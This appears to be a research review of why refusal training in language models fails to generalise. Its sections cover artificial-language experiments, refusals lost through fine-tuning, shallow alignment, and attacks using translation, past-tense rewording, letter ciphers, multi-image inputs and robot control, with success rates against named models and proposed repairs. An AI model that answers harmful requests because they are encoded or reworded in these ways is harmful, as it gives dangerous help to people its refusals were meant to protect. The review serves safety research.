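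Both results can be right. A silhouette score counts variation in every direction, whereas Aziz and colleagues looked along only one. A small but consistent difference in that direction could be hidden by larger differences in others. The studies also used different models and mostly different languages.

Ivanova's intervention is the most useful for interpreting the withheld tokens. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The later stages of the model could therefore still produce refusals in these languages when the refusal signal reached them. The same experiment would be easy to run in the artificial language, by adding the difference between the unsafe and safe means to the activations for a request containing K and checking whether the model writes null tokens.

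## What refusal training builds on, and how easily it is undone

A model that answers an unsafe request containing K can still carry out the operation, even though refusal training taught it to refuse such requests when they contain the synonym D. If refusal is only a small addition to that ability, further training might remove the refusal, and the model would then answer requests it used to refuse.

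When a withheld token defeats refusal, the weights stay fixed and the input is new to refusal training. Further training, by contrast, changes the weights, and it can defeat refusal even on requests the model has refused many times. Brittleness is how easily a model loses its refusals after small changes to its weights.

### Capabilities and wrappers

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, the earlier study by an overlapping team, tested what happens to an ability when fine-tuning seems to remove it. Fine-tuning might delete the ability, make the model rely on a different one, or leave it in place and change only what the model does with the result.

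To tell these apart, the 2023 team needed a definition of capability that did not depend on the model's output. They split each input into an identifier, which specifies what to do, and the data to do it to. In the toy language these are the task tokens and the text tokens. If f is the function that gives the correct answer, the model has the capability when, for every input with the right identifier, some layer l satisfies

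```
Read_l(activations) = f(data)
```

Read_l is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The answer has to be available somewhere inside the model, but the model doesn't have to output it. The definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit circuit can add 8-bit numbers but not larger ones.

Fine-tuning may then turn f into g(f(data)), where g, which the team calls a wrapper, is a small change applied to the result. Suppose the toy model refuses D D z y w x by writing a a a a. If refusal is a wrapper, the model may still compute the transformed text x w y z internally, but if refusal training deleted the ability to transform the text, no layer would contain x w y z.

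### Counting with a planted shortcut

The experiments mostly used a counting task. In one version, the team used Tracr, a software library that converts a short program into transformer weights, so they knew exactly what the model computed before fine-tuning. In the other, they taught a minGPT model to count by training it on strings from a probabilistic grammar. Both models could count the letter a, and the team fine-tuned them to count the letter b.

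They also planted a shortcut. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's exceeded the number of a's by a constant, which was one in the grammar version. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting a's and adding one:

| String | Number of b's | Number of a's, plus one |
|---|---|---|
| b c a b (shortcut holds) | 2 | 2 |
| a c a b (shortcut fails) | 1 | 3 |

In the grammar version, the team also varied how often the model had counted b's in pretraining, from 0.1% of counting items to 30%. When b was rare, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on strings where the shortcut held. Its accuracy at counting a's also fell quickly, so it seemed to have forgotten how to count them. The model learned to count b's properly when b was more common in pretraining, even if most of its fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

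Three tests showed that it often had not. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's accuracy at counting a's and reduced its accuracy on the new task, as expected if those neurons added one to the count of a's. The team chose the neurons for their effect on counting a's, so some improvement was likely, but the small number needed is good evidence for a wrapper.

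The team also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the number of a's from each block's activations. They used strings without the shortcut, so a probe could not succeed just by subtracting one from the number of b's. The probes usually worked about as well on the fine-tuned models as on the original, but less well when b had been rare and the learning rate was higher. In the Tracr model, the attention heads still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

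The last test was "revival", in which the team trained the fine-tuned model to count a's again. The model recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 when b had been rare. A comparison model first trained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Revival was therefore only modestly faster when b was rare, which is where the evidence for a wrapper is strongest, so the pruning result is better evidence than revival.

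### Stories without twists

The counting models learned to do a different task, not to decline one. A closer parallel to refusal comes from the team's experiment with TinyStories, a collection of simple English stories. They trained small language models to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. Finally, they trained the models on twists again and used a classifier to measure how often twists appeared. These are the results for the higher of two fine-tuning rates:

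| Training against twists | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second row is the most useful because the model wrote no more twists than the control after this treatment, but 30 steps of retraining brought it to 56%, against 31% for the control. A test of its output before retraining would suggest that the ability had gone. The other two methods left many twists in place, so the quick recovery of those models is less surprising.

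The percentages are imprecise. All but one match a whole number of stories out of 16, which suggests very small samples, and the third row falls from 88% to 50% before rising again. During revival, the training loss fell faster and to a lower level than in the comparison models, which supports the general result without relying on the story counts.

### The order in which a model learns two tasks

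The wrapper experiments treat the pretrained ability as given. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) changed how the model acquired its abilities and then tested how precisely refusal training could target one of them. It studied over-refusal, the opposite of the failure with K.

Their model has to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Nothing names the task, so the model must infer it from four solved examples:

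```
tbqre:t   mkoza:m   hulix:h   pvwsd:p   gancy:?
```

The answer is g because each example copies the first symbol. If the labels were e, a, x and d, the answer would be y.

Bruijns and colleagues pretrained two-layer transformers on either a balanced or an imbalanced mix of sequences. The balanced mix was half copy-first and half copy-last throughout. The imbalanced mix began as 90% copy-last and moved gradually to half. All 100 imbalanced runs learned to solve new sequences of both kinds, compared with 22 of 100 balanced runs. The other balanced runs memorised training sequences and, on new ones, did little better than choosing at random between the first and last symbols. When every pass used fresh training data, 19 of 20 imbalanced runs succeeded, but none of the 20 balanced runs did.

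The mixture did not have to change during training. When the researchers kept it at 85 to 15 throughout, all five runs still generalised, though more slowly. The successful conditions all let the model learn one task before the other. Some other settings, such as different learning rates, also let balanced runs generalise reliably, but these settings were less common.

### Refusing one task and not the other

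The researchers next trained each successful model to give a refusal symbol for one task and continue answering the other. In this stage, 90% of sequences came from the task to refuse and 10% from the task to keep answering. Both groups learned to refuse, but the balanced models also refused many sequences from the task they were supposed to keep answering, which the imbalanced models rarely did.

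This over-refusal was mostly temporary. Accuracy on the kept task fell early in refusal training and then recovered, presumably because the training data still included correct answers for that task. A developer who stopped early, or left out examples of a harmless task, would see more over-refusal. The comparison also covers only the 22 balanced runs that generalised, and those runs may be unusual.

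To find out why the groups differed, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention output with its average, which removes anything specific to the current input. In the imbalanced models, accuracy stayed at 99.1% on copy-last and fell to 2.06% on copy-first. In the balanced models, it fell on both, to 42.9% on copy-last and 51.9% on copy-first.

In the imbalanced models, copying the last symbol appears to be a default that the second attention layer overrides when the examples require it. With 50 equally likely symbols, a string's first and last symbols match 2% of the time, so a model that always copied the last symbol would score about 2% on copy-first, almost exactly the observed figure. The two balanced scores add up to about 95%, which fits a model that can still copy from either end but no longer reliably selects the correct one.

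For a more direct view, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on a sequence whose example labels pointed to the wrong task, replaced one component's activations with those from the correct run, and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. They did this separately for the keys in the second attention layer, which help determine which tokens the layer attends to, and for the input to that layer's MLP.

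| Component restored | Imbalanced: copy-first | Imbalanced: copy-last | Balanced: copy-first | Balanced: copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| MLP input | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The balanced models use the same pathway for both tasks. The imbalanced models use partly separate pathways, though these overlap considerably and the runs vary widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points. After refusal training, patching the same components could cause a refusal. Training had evidently tied refusal to the components the model already used for the task, so refusal could spread from one task to the other when they shared a pathway.

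Across all the settings tested, models with more specialised components over-refused less. The correlation was −0.70 in two-layer models but only −0.21 in four-layer ones, so specialisation may explain less of the over-refusal in deeper networks.

Bruijns and colleagues treat separate pathways as desirable, which is right for over-refusal. But developers also want refusal to spread from a familiar token, such as D, to a withheld synonym, such as K. If a model processed both through one pathway, training it to refuse requests with D would be more likely to affect requests with K. Separate pathways might therefore reduce over-refusal but make mismatched generalisation worse. This is a prediction, because the study did not withhold any symbols from refusal training. The best arrangement would use one pathway for all names of the same operation and separate pathways for different operations,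 but it isn't obvious that any simple ordering of the data would produce that.

### Rules that ordinary output does not test

A second experiment used an artificial language of short profiles, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". The grammar has nine features, including name, job and pet, and each sentence describes five of them. Five rules restrict how features can be combined, though a sentence can break these rules and still be grammatical. For example, anyone named Alice must be a builder, and anyone with a pet crane must be a doctor. The second rule has priority, so someone named Alice with a pet crane must be a doctor.

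Bruijns and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers on sentences, some of which broke the rules, and then fine-tuned them only on sentences that followed the rules. At every stage of pretraining, 40% of the sentences for the balanced models broke a rule. For the imbalanced models, the share rose from 5% to 80% over pretraining and also averaged 40%. Each group had 20 runs.

After fine-tuning, both groups wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences when generating freely. The researchers then gave them 250 prompts, such as "This person is named Alice and works as a", that each triggered one rule and stopped just before the word it governed. The balanced models gave significantly more probability to forbidden answers than the other group did. The training data contained none of these prompts, so the test measured whether a rule extended to new sentences. Free generation may have been an easier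 test because a model can produce sentences much like those it saw in fine-tuning.

In a further control, early examples mattered most. When the researchers reversed the imbalanced order to put most of the rule-breaking sentences at the beginning, the models looked better at the end of pretraining than those trained in the original order. But after fine-tuning, they did as badly as models whose pretraining data had been 80% rule-breaking throughout. Models that began with 5% rule-breaking data did about as well as those that stayed at 5%.

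When the researchers blocked first-layer attention from the last word of the prompt to the word that triggered the rule, both groups of models broke more rules, but the increase was larger in the imbalanced models. The pretraining order that made rules more reliable on new prompts therefore also made them more dependent on a single connection. The researchers did not continue training after the fine-tuning stage, so it is unknown whether this dependence would make the rules easier to lose in further training.

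### Losing refusals in ordinary fine-tuning

The 2023 team predicted that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found this effect in two chat models of the time. They fine-tuned each model on standard collections of harmless instructions, then gave it 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. A GPT-4 judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

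After one pass through Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 7B chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, another dataset, raised it somewhat less, and training on deliberately harmful data raised it much more. The test requests were ordinary ones that the original models nearly always refused, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the change.

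Most refusals survived the harmless training, but the losses were uneven across topics. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining data may have differed. If thin coverage is the reason, it would mean that refusals are more durable on topics the safety data covers well, but they could not check this without access to either company's data.

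Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data only partly prevented this increase. The rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the total. In a separate analysis of the main directions in each weight matrix, the share was about 2.5%. Disabling either set removed most refusals and left general abilities largely intact, much as removing a few neurons had restored counting in the small models.

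This looks like a wrapper in a real model, but the method searches specifically for weights that affect refusals and little else, so it provides less evidence about refusal machinery that overlaps with other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues, who studied the directions of the weight change, found no such separation in newer models.

The researchers also froze the weights they had identified and fine-tuned the rest, but this protected refusals only against small amounts of training. They suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the original mechanism. Further training can therefore defeat a refusal mechanism without erasing it.

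### Refusal in the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much the next-token probabilities of chat models differed from those of their pretrained versions at each position in a harmful response. The differences were largest in the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

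Simple arithmetic shows why such a change can look sufficient. The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is

```
P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token)
```

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The whole response then has a probability of 0.0009, so an ordinary test will almost never produce it. But if something makes the model produce that first token, the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. The 2024 paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

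Without refusal training, the pretrained Llama-2 7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test instructions and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started the response with a standard refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the models how a refusal continues, so safety training only needed to make the opening more likely. After safety training, Llama-2 7B chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

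The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example responses do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. Supervised fine-tuning in the artificial language also includes no examples of a transformation that the model should break off.

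Qi and colleagues then tried to make refusal deeper by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B chat on 256 examples. Half the time, the refusal in these examples came after the beginning of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions in the training to preserve the model's usefulness. When the experimenters supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the model completed it 42.1% to 57.0% of the time before this training and 2.8% to 4.5% afterwards. Its score on a general test of usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

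### Depth and durability

Deeper refusal helped less against fine-tuning. The improved model lost fewer refusals than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Qi and colleagues got better protection by penalising changes to the probabilities of the first five output tokens during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summarisation raised Llama-2 7B chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma lost hardly any refusals when fine-tuned on harmless data, even without the penalty, so the loss is not inevitable.

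The penalty also kept the rate of harmful answers to about 11% or less after harmful training, compared with around 80% or 90% without the penalty. But it works only if whoever runs the training applies it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do that, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

Later work confirms that a few tokens matter a great deal. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model favoured more than its pretrained version did when responding to harmful prompts. As the researchers fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in these tokens and its rate of safe responses fell together.

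Wang and colleagues also changed the tokens' probabilities directly. Raising them reduced harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the probabilities of the same number of random tokens had almost no effect. Suppressing the original tokens increased harmful responses only to 41.5%, so the evidence that refusal depends on them is weaker. The test is also described as using the pretrained Qwen model, not the instruction-tuned one. If that is correct, the test shows that the tokens can produce a refusal, but not how much an instruction-tuned model depends on them to refuse.

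Their repair, called PACT, penalises changes in confidence on these tokens and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained. They tested it on four open models, with up to 10% harmful data in the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on the new tasks stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Harmful responses fell to between 5.75% and 9.27% on one set of test prompts, but on another they were still between 13.5% and 29.5%.

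Changing the order of safety training can also produce deeper refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged training with standard DPO in three models, measuring how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Total suppression over the first 128 positions was about three times as large with staged training. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with DPO. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting when a response already had a harmful opening. The unsafe responses came from the same distribution as the training data, so the measurement does not show whether the deeper refusal extends to new kinds of request.

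"Shallow" describes a model's output and may not describe its internal activity. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, partway through a response, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless responses using the activations at these tokens, and the separation improved as the response went on. Activations at the last word the model had written gave a much weaker signal. The model therefore seems to retain information about harm long after it has become unlikely to refuse. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate inside a model.

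It is hard to say which repair works best. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, reviewed 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. In response, they built a shared set of tests. Until researchers widely use common tests, the rates of harmful answers reported in different papers are not directly comparable.

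### Does one mechanism explain both failures?

The wrapper account offers a simple explanation for both. Refusal training leaves the ability in place and adds a small change on top. The model uses the original ability when an unfamiliar input fails to activate that change, or when further training weakens or bypasses it.

This explains why the model can still answer. If safety training had removed the ability to transform text or to explain something dangerous, a new symbol or a little further training would not restore it so easily. Both failures require the ability to survive, but this does not show that refusal breaks down in the same place in both cases.

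To refuse a request, a model has to respond to something that marks the request as unsafe, and then make a refusal the likely opening of its answer. The withheld token seems to interfere with the first step, since the weight change that normally responds to unsafe inputs hardly responded to it. Deeper alignment would not obviously help, because if the model does not react to the request as unsafe, nothing would prompt it to stop later.

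The evidence on further fine-tuning points more towards the opening of the answer, but it is not conclusive. Wang and colleagues measured a fall in confidence on refusal words. Output probabilities cannot show whether a model no longer recognises harmful requests or still recognises them but has lost the tendency to refuse.

The repairs give better, though mixed, evidence on whether the two failures share a mechanism. Training Llama-2 to recover from a harmful opening almost eliminated that failure while the weights stayed fixed, but the model could still lose its refusals in harmful fine-tuning. The penalty on the first five tokens protected refusals during fine-tuning, but it only preserves what the model already does, so it cannot extend refusal to inputs the model never refused. If one mechanism caused both failures, one would expect a remedy for either to help more with the other. Recovery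 training did partly protect refusals during harmless fine-tuning, which suggests some overlap.

The artificial language would allow a cleaner test, because researchers could produce both failures in the same model. They could take a model that refuses D with unsafe text, train it further on safe inputs alone until it began to answer, and then compare its activations on D with the original model's activations on K, layer by layer. If the unsafe feature were missing from the same early layers in both cases, one explanation might account for both failures. If the retrained model still represented the D request as unsafe but answered anyway, developers would need to treat coverage and durability as separate problems, because adding K to the refusal data would broaden refusal without making it harder to undo.

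## Real language models on unfamiliar inputs

In the artificial language, a request containing K means the same as one containing D. The model can carry out the K request but mostly fails to refuse it. To show the same failure in a real language model, a study needs a harmful request in two forms with the same meaning, a refusal rate for each form, and a separate check that the model can work in the unfamiliar form. Most studies have the refusal rates but lack the check.

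### Translation and the past tense

Translation was one of the earliest tests. According to *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025), Deng and colleagues (2024) found that translated requests got past refusal more often when the model had seen less of the language in training. This agreed with earlier results from Yong and colleagues (2023).

Broomfield and colleagues repeated the test on six models from 2024 with Welsh and Tamil, which make up 0.012% and 0.047% of a large web crawl. GPT-4o engaged with 10% of harmful requests in English, 24% in Welsh and 8% in Tamil. GPT-4o mini engaged with 9%, 18% and 28%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Gemini 1.5 models stayed at or below 3% in all three languages. But the models tested properly understood only 44.82% of the text instructions in Welsh and Tamil overall, so a low rate may reflect confusion as well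 as refusal. Ivanova's later results for Tajik and Bashkir show that translation still works on some models.

A much smaller change, such as putting the request in the past tense, can also get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. The repeated attempts explain part of the increase, but a single attempt succeeded for 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. With Llama-3 70B as a stricter judge, the rate for GPT-4o over 20 attempts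 was 65%.

Putting a request in the past tense slightly changes its meaning, because a question about the past can have a harmless historical answer. Future-tense versions worked less well than past-tense ones on every model, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. If refusal data contain few past-tense requests, the failure resembles the one with K. If the second explanation is right, the models have generalised, but to a rule that their developers did not intend.

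The same study also added the missing form to training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them:

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Borderline harmless requests refused |
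|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Once the training data included past-tense requests, refusal generalised easily to new ones. But the model also refused harmless requests, and did so more often when the data contained fewer ordinary conversations. The test requests used the same kind of rewording as the training data, so the result does not show that the model got any better at refusing requests in other unfamiliar forms.

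### The same words in another structure

Broomfield and colleagues define their problem much as the withheld-token test does, by requiring that a safe response to one version of a request guarantee a safe response to every version with the same meaning. They spread the same text over several turns of a conversation or put it into one or more images, and in some versions they also used ciphers.

In text, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single turn and 24.1% over several turns. This small difference in average rates hid how often the two structures succeeded with different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. Random variation between responses would produce some such mismatches, but it would not obviously favour one structure so strongly.

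Images made a larger difference, and whether one image or several had the greater effect depended on the model. GPT-4o engaged with 10% of harmful requests given as plain text, 13% given as a single image and 37% when the text was divided among several images. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the rates were 3%, 72% and 30%. A developer who had made one of these models safe with single images could not assume it was also safe with several.

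The scoring makes it hard to separate refusal from inability, because an automated grader scored a response zero both when the model refused and when it failed to decode the request. The models properly understood only 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images, so the lower success rate of image attacks in those languages (8.58%, compared with 22.35% for their English equivalents) is not good evidence that the models were safer in them.

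Models also refused harmless requests in unfamiliar forms. Broomfield and colleagues encoded 90 harmless instructions in two visual formats, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of the resulting inputs. The model engaged with only 1% of harmful requests in one format, a colour cipher spread over several images, and with 25% in the other, which divided the text among images with coloured backgrounds. The 1% figure would look like successful generalisation to anyone who tested only harmful inputs.

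Broomfield and colleagues suggest that ciphers may be more common in safety data than in pretraining, so that a model learns to associate the format itself with harm. That would be the reverse of the coverage gap in the artificial language. They offer no direct evidence about these models' training data.

Their proposed defence gives better evidence that the models had the ability to refuse. The model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction and responds to that. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. On the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a set of filtering tools from Nvidia, held the attack success rate to a similar 7% but blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

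GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing in this test. It could therefore recover the request from the images and recognise that it should refuse, but it often did not refuse when it responded without rewriting first. In the artificial language, the equivalent defence would replace K with D before the model responds. Unlike this substitution, the rewriting prompt also asks the model to state the input's core intent, which may make harm easier to notice even without a change of format.

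### Refusal and ability under the same cipher

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the withheld-token test. Its main transformation replaces each letter with another fixed letter. The mapping is one-to-one, like those in the artificial language, but it disguises the request instead of being the task. Anyone with the key can recover the exact original text, so a difference in meaning cannot explain a difference in refusal.

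Most models cannot use an arbitrary cipher straight away. Before any practice, Llama-3 8B scored zero on every test in the cipher, including the rate of harmful answers. Li and colleagues therefore taught it the cipher by fine-tuning it on encoded mathematics problems, science questions and ordinary conversations. They then measured ability and refusal with 100 items per test, in both ordinary text and cipher, and averaged three runs. A response counted as harmful only if two judge models both rated it at least 3 out of 5. These are the results when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests:

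| Llama-3 8B after learning the cipher | Ordinary text | Cipher |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3% | 41.7% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 69.7% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | 1.7% | 40.3% |

The model's ability carried over almost completely, but it answered about 40% of harmful requests that it would nearly always have refused in ordinary text. Fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal, as it did in the experiments on brittleness, but in that case harmful answers in ordinary text should also have increased, and they stayed below 2%.

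The study's headline figures are higher but less informative. Harmful answers from GPT-4.1 mini rose from 13.3% in ordinary text to 74.3% in cipher, and those from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. But a tenth of the practice material in these runs consisted of encoded harmful requests with harmful answers, so the models had practised what the researchers then tested. With Llama-3 8B, raising the share of such material from zero to a fifth increased harmful answers in cipher from 40.3% to 79.7%, while ability showed no clear trend.

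Commercial models can also learn the cipher from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. When all the examples were harmless, Gemini 3 Flash answered 1% of harmful requests in ordinary text and 11% in cipher. Its scores on the three ability tests changed by 1 to 6 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 28%, but its general-knowledge score fell from 90% to 59%. Li and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the model cautiously withholding answers or asking for clarification. Unexpectedly, Claude gave fewer harmful answers (12%) when the prompt included harmful examples. Anthropic's filters may have reacted to those examples, but nobody outside the company can check.

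Benchmark questions have short right answers, but harmful requests usually ask for longer text, so benchmarks may not measure the ability needed to answer them. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the 100 harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure and similar length. In the models trained on some harmful material, success on these harmless requests was only 0.7 to 4.4 points lower in cipher, while the rate of harmful answers was 51 to 64 points higher. The withheld-token test has no matched set of harmless requests.

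Harmful answers also depended on the model's ability, as expected, when the researchers corrupted the cipher. After they deleted 30% of the symbols, Llama-3 8B could hardly answer any benchmark questions, and harmful answers fell to 5.7%. Inserting extra symbols at the same rate also ruined the benchmark scores, but harmful answers stayed at 45%. Human reviewers found that the model still followed 28% of the matched harmless requests coherently. It had kept a rough understanding that was enough for open-ended writing but not for exact answers, so a poor benchmark score doesn't prove that a model is unable to comply.

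### What restores refusal in the cipher

Li and colleagues also tested whether more refusal training would help by adding refusals, in either ordinary or encoded text, to the material from which Llama-3 8B learned the cipher. Refusals in ordinary text made little difference, and the rate of harmful answers in cipher was 38.3%. Encoding the same refusals reduced the rate to 8.3%, while the three ability scores stayed about the same. Because the two sets of refusals differed only in form, the form caused the drop. This agrees with the past-tense result. The ability tests contained no borderline harmless requests, so they could not have revealed over-refusal.

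Harmful answers also fell, from 40.3% to 14.3%, when the model had to write out the decoded request before answering. As with the rewriting defence, putting the request into ordinary text let the model use refusals it had already learned.

The internal evidence suggests that encoding a request weakens the model's signal of harm. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama-3 8B's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in ordinary text, then applied them to encoded requests. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. In layers 16 to 20, AUC was about 99% for ordinary text and 80% for the cipher. In the first eight layers, the classifiers did no better than guessing on encoded requests.

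They then copied activations from a harmful request in ordinary text into the model as it processed the encoded version. In the model trained without harmful material, this cut harmful answers from 52% to 2%, so the later parts of the model can still produce a refusal. The model may have lacked more than a harm signal, because the copied activations also carry other information about the plain-text request.

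Newer models fail in different ways. GPT-5.3 Instant gave harmful answers to 1% of encoded requests and refused in ordinary English, rather than in the cipher, 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty responses marked as refusals, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider. These empty responses prevent harmful answers, but they don't show that the models recognised what each request meant, because a system that rejects every encoded message would respond in the same way.

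### From text to robot control

Robot control is a different kind of unfamiliar setting, in which the model must act on a request instead of answering it. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on five tasks with a two-armed table-top robot. The models were four from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One task is to attack a doll. The other four, such as heating a pressurised can, sound like ordinary chores but are dangerous because of the objects involved.

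The researchers kept the tasks and objects the same and changed how the model interacted with them:

| What the model did | Share refused on safety grounds |
|---|---|
| Gave a user instructions in text | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text, told that it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for a simulated robot, without images | 25% |
| Moved simulated grippers using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
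| Set the simulated robot's joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models then controlled a physical robot. They refused in 18% of 612 trials when they directed the grippers. Three of them also controlled the joints directly and refused in 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. The difference between text and the physical robot was greatest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused every request in text and none on the robot.

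The study did not measure ability separately, and the models most often failed to refuse because they misidentified an object. If a model mistakes a doll for a bag, the request looks harmless to it. The object list partly controls for this. With the objects named, the models refused 172 of 210 text requests for a plan involving the can, a toaster or a battery. When they controlled a robot and had the same list, they refused none of the trials on those three tasks. Misidentification is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in refusals.

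A model that has the right names still has to work out the danger. In the 174 runs where models went along with heating the can, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models mentioned these hazards in text. In another task, combining two cleaning products, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those 21. These look more like failures to apply knowledge than failures of a refusal rule.

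The doll task is closer to mismatched generalisation but harder to judge, because stabbing a doll doesn't necessarily harm anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task in every text sample that named the objects, but attempted it in every simulated trial with the same names. The two Claude models gave a user text instructions for the task every time. Of the 69 refusals that models made before moving the physical robot, 35 depended on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. These refusals might disappear if the camera gave a clearer view.

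The samples are also small. Each combination of model, task and robot interface had five simulated trials, and each task had a single wording. The overall drop from 73% to about 19% is too large and too consistent across models to be due to chance, but the figures for individual models and tasks are rough.

### Training meant to generalise more widely

If refusal depends too much on the form of the training examples, developers can try to teach the model the reasons for refusing. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Developers give a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant rules, record its reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then train the model on the same prompt without the rules, so that it learns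 to recall and apply them itself, and follow this with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this method for o1 and o3.

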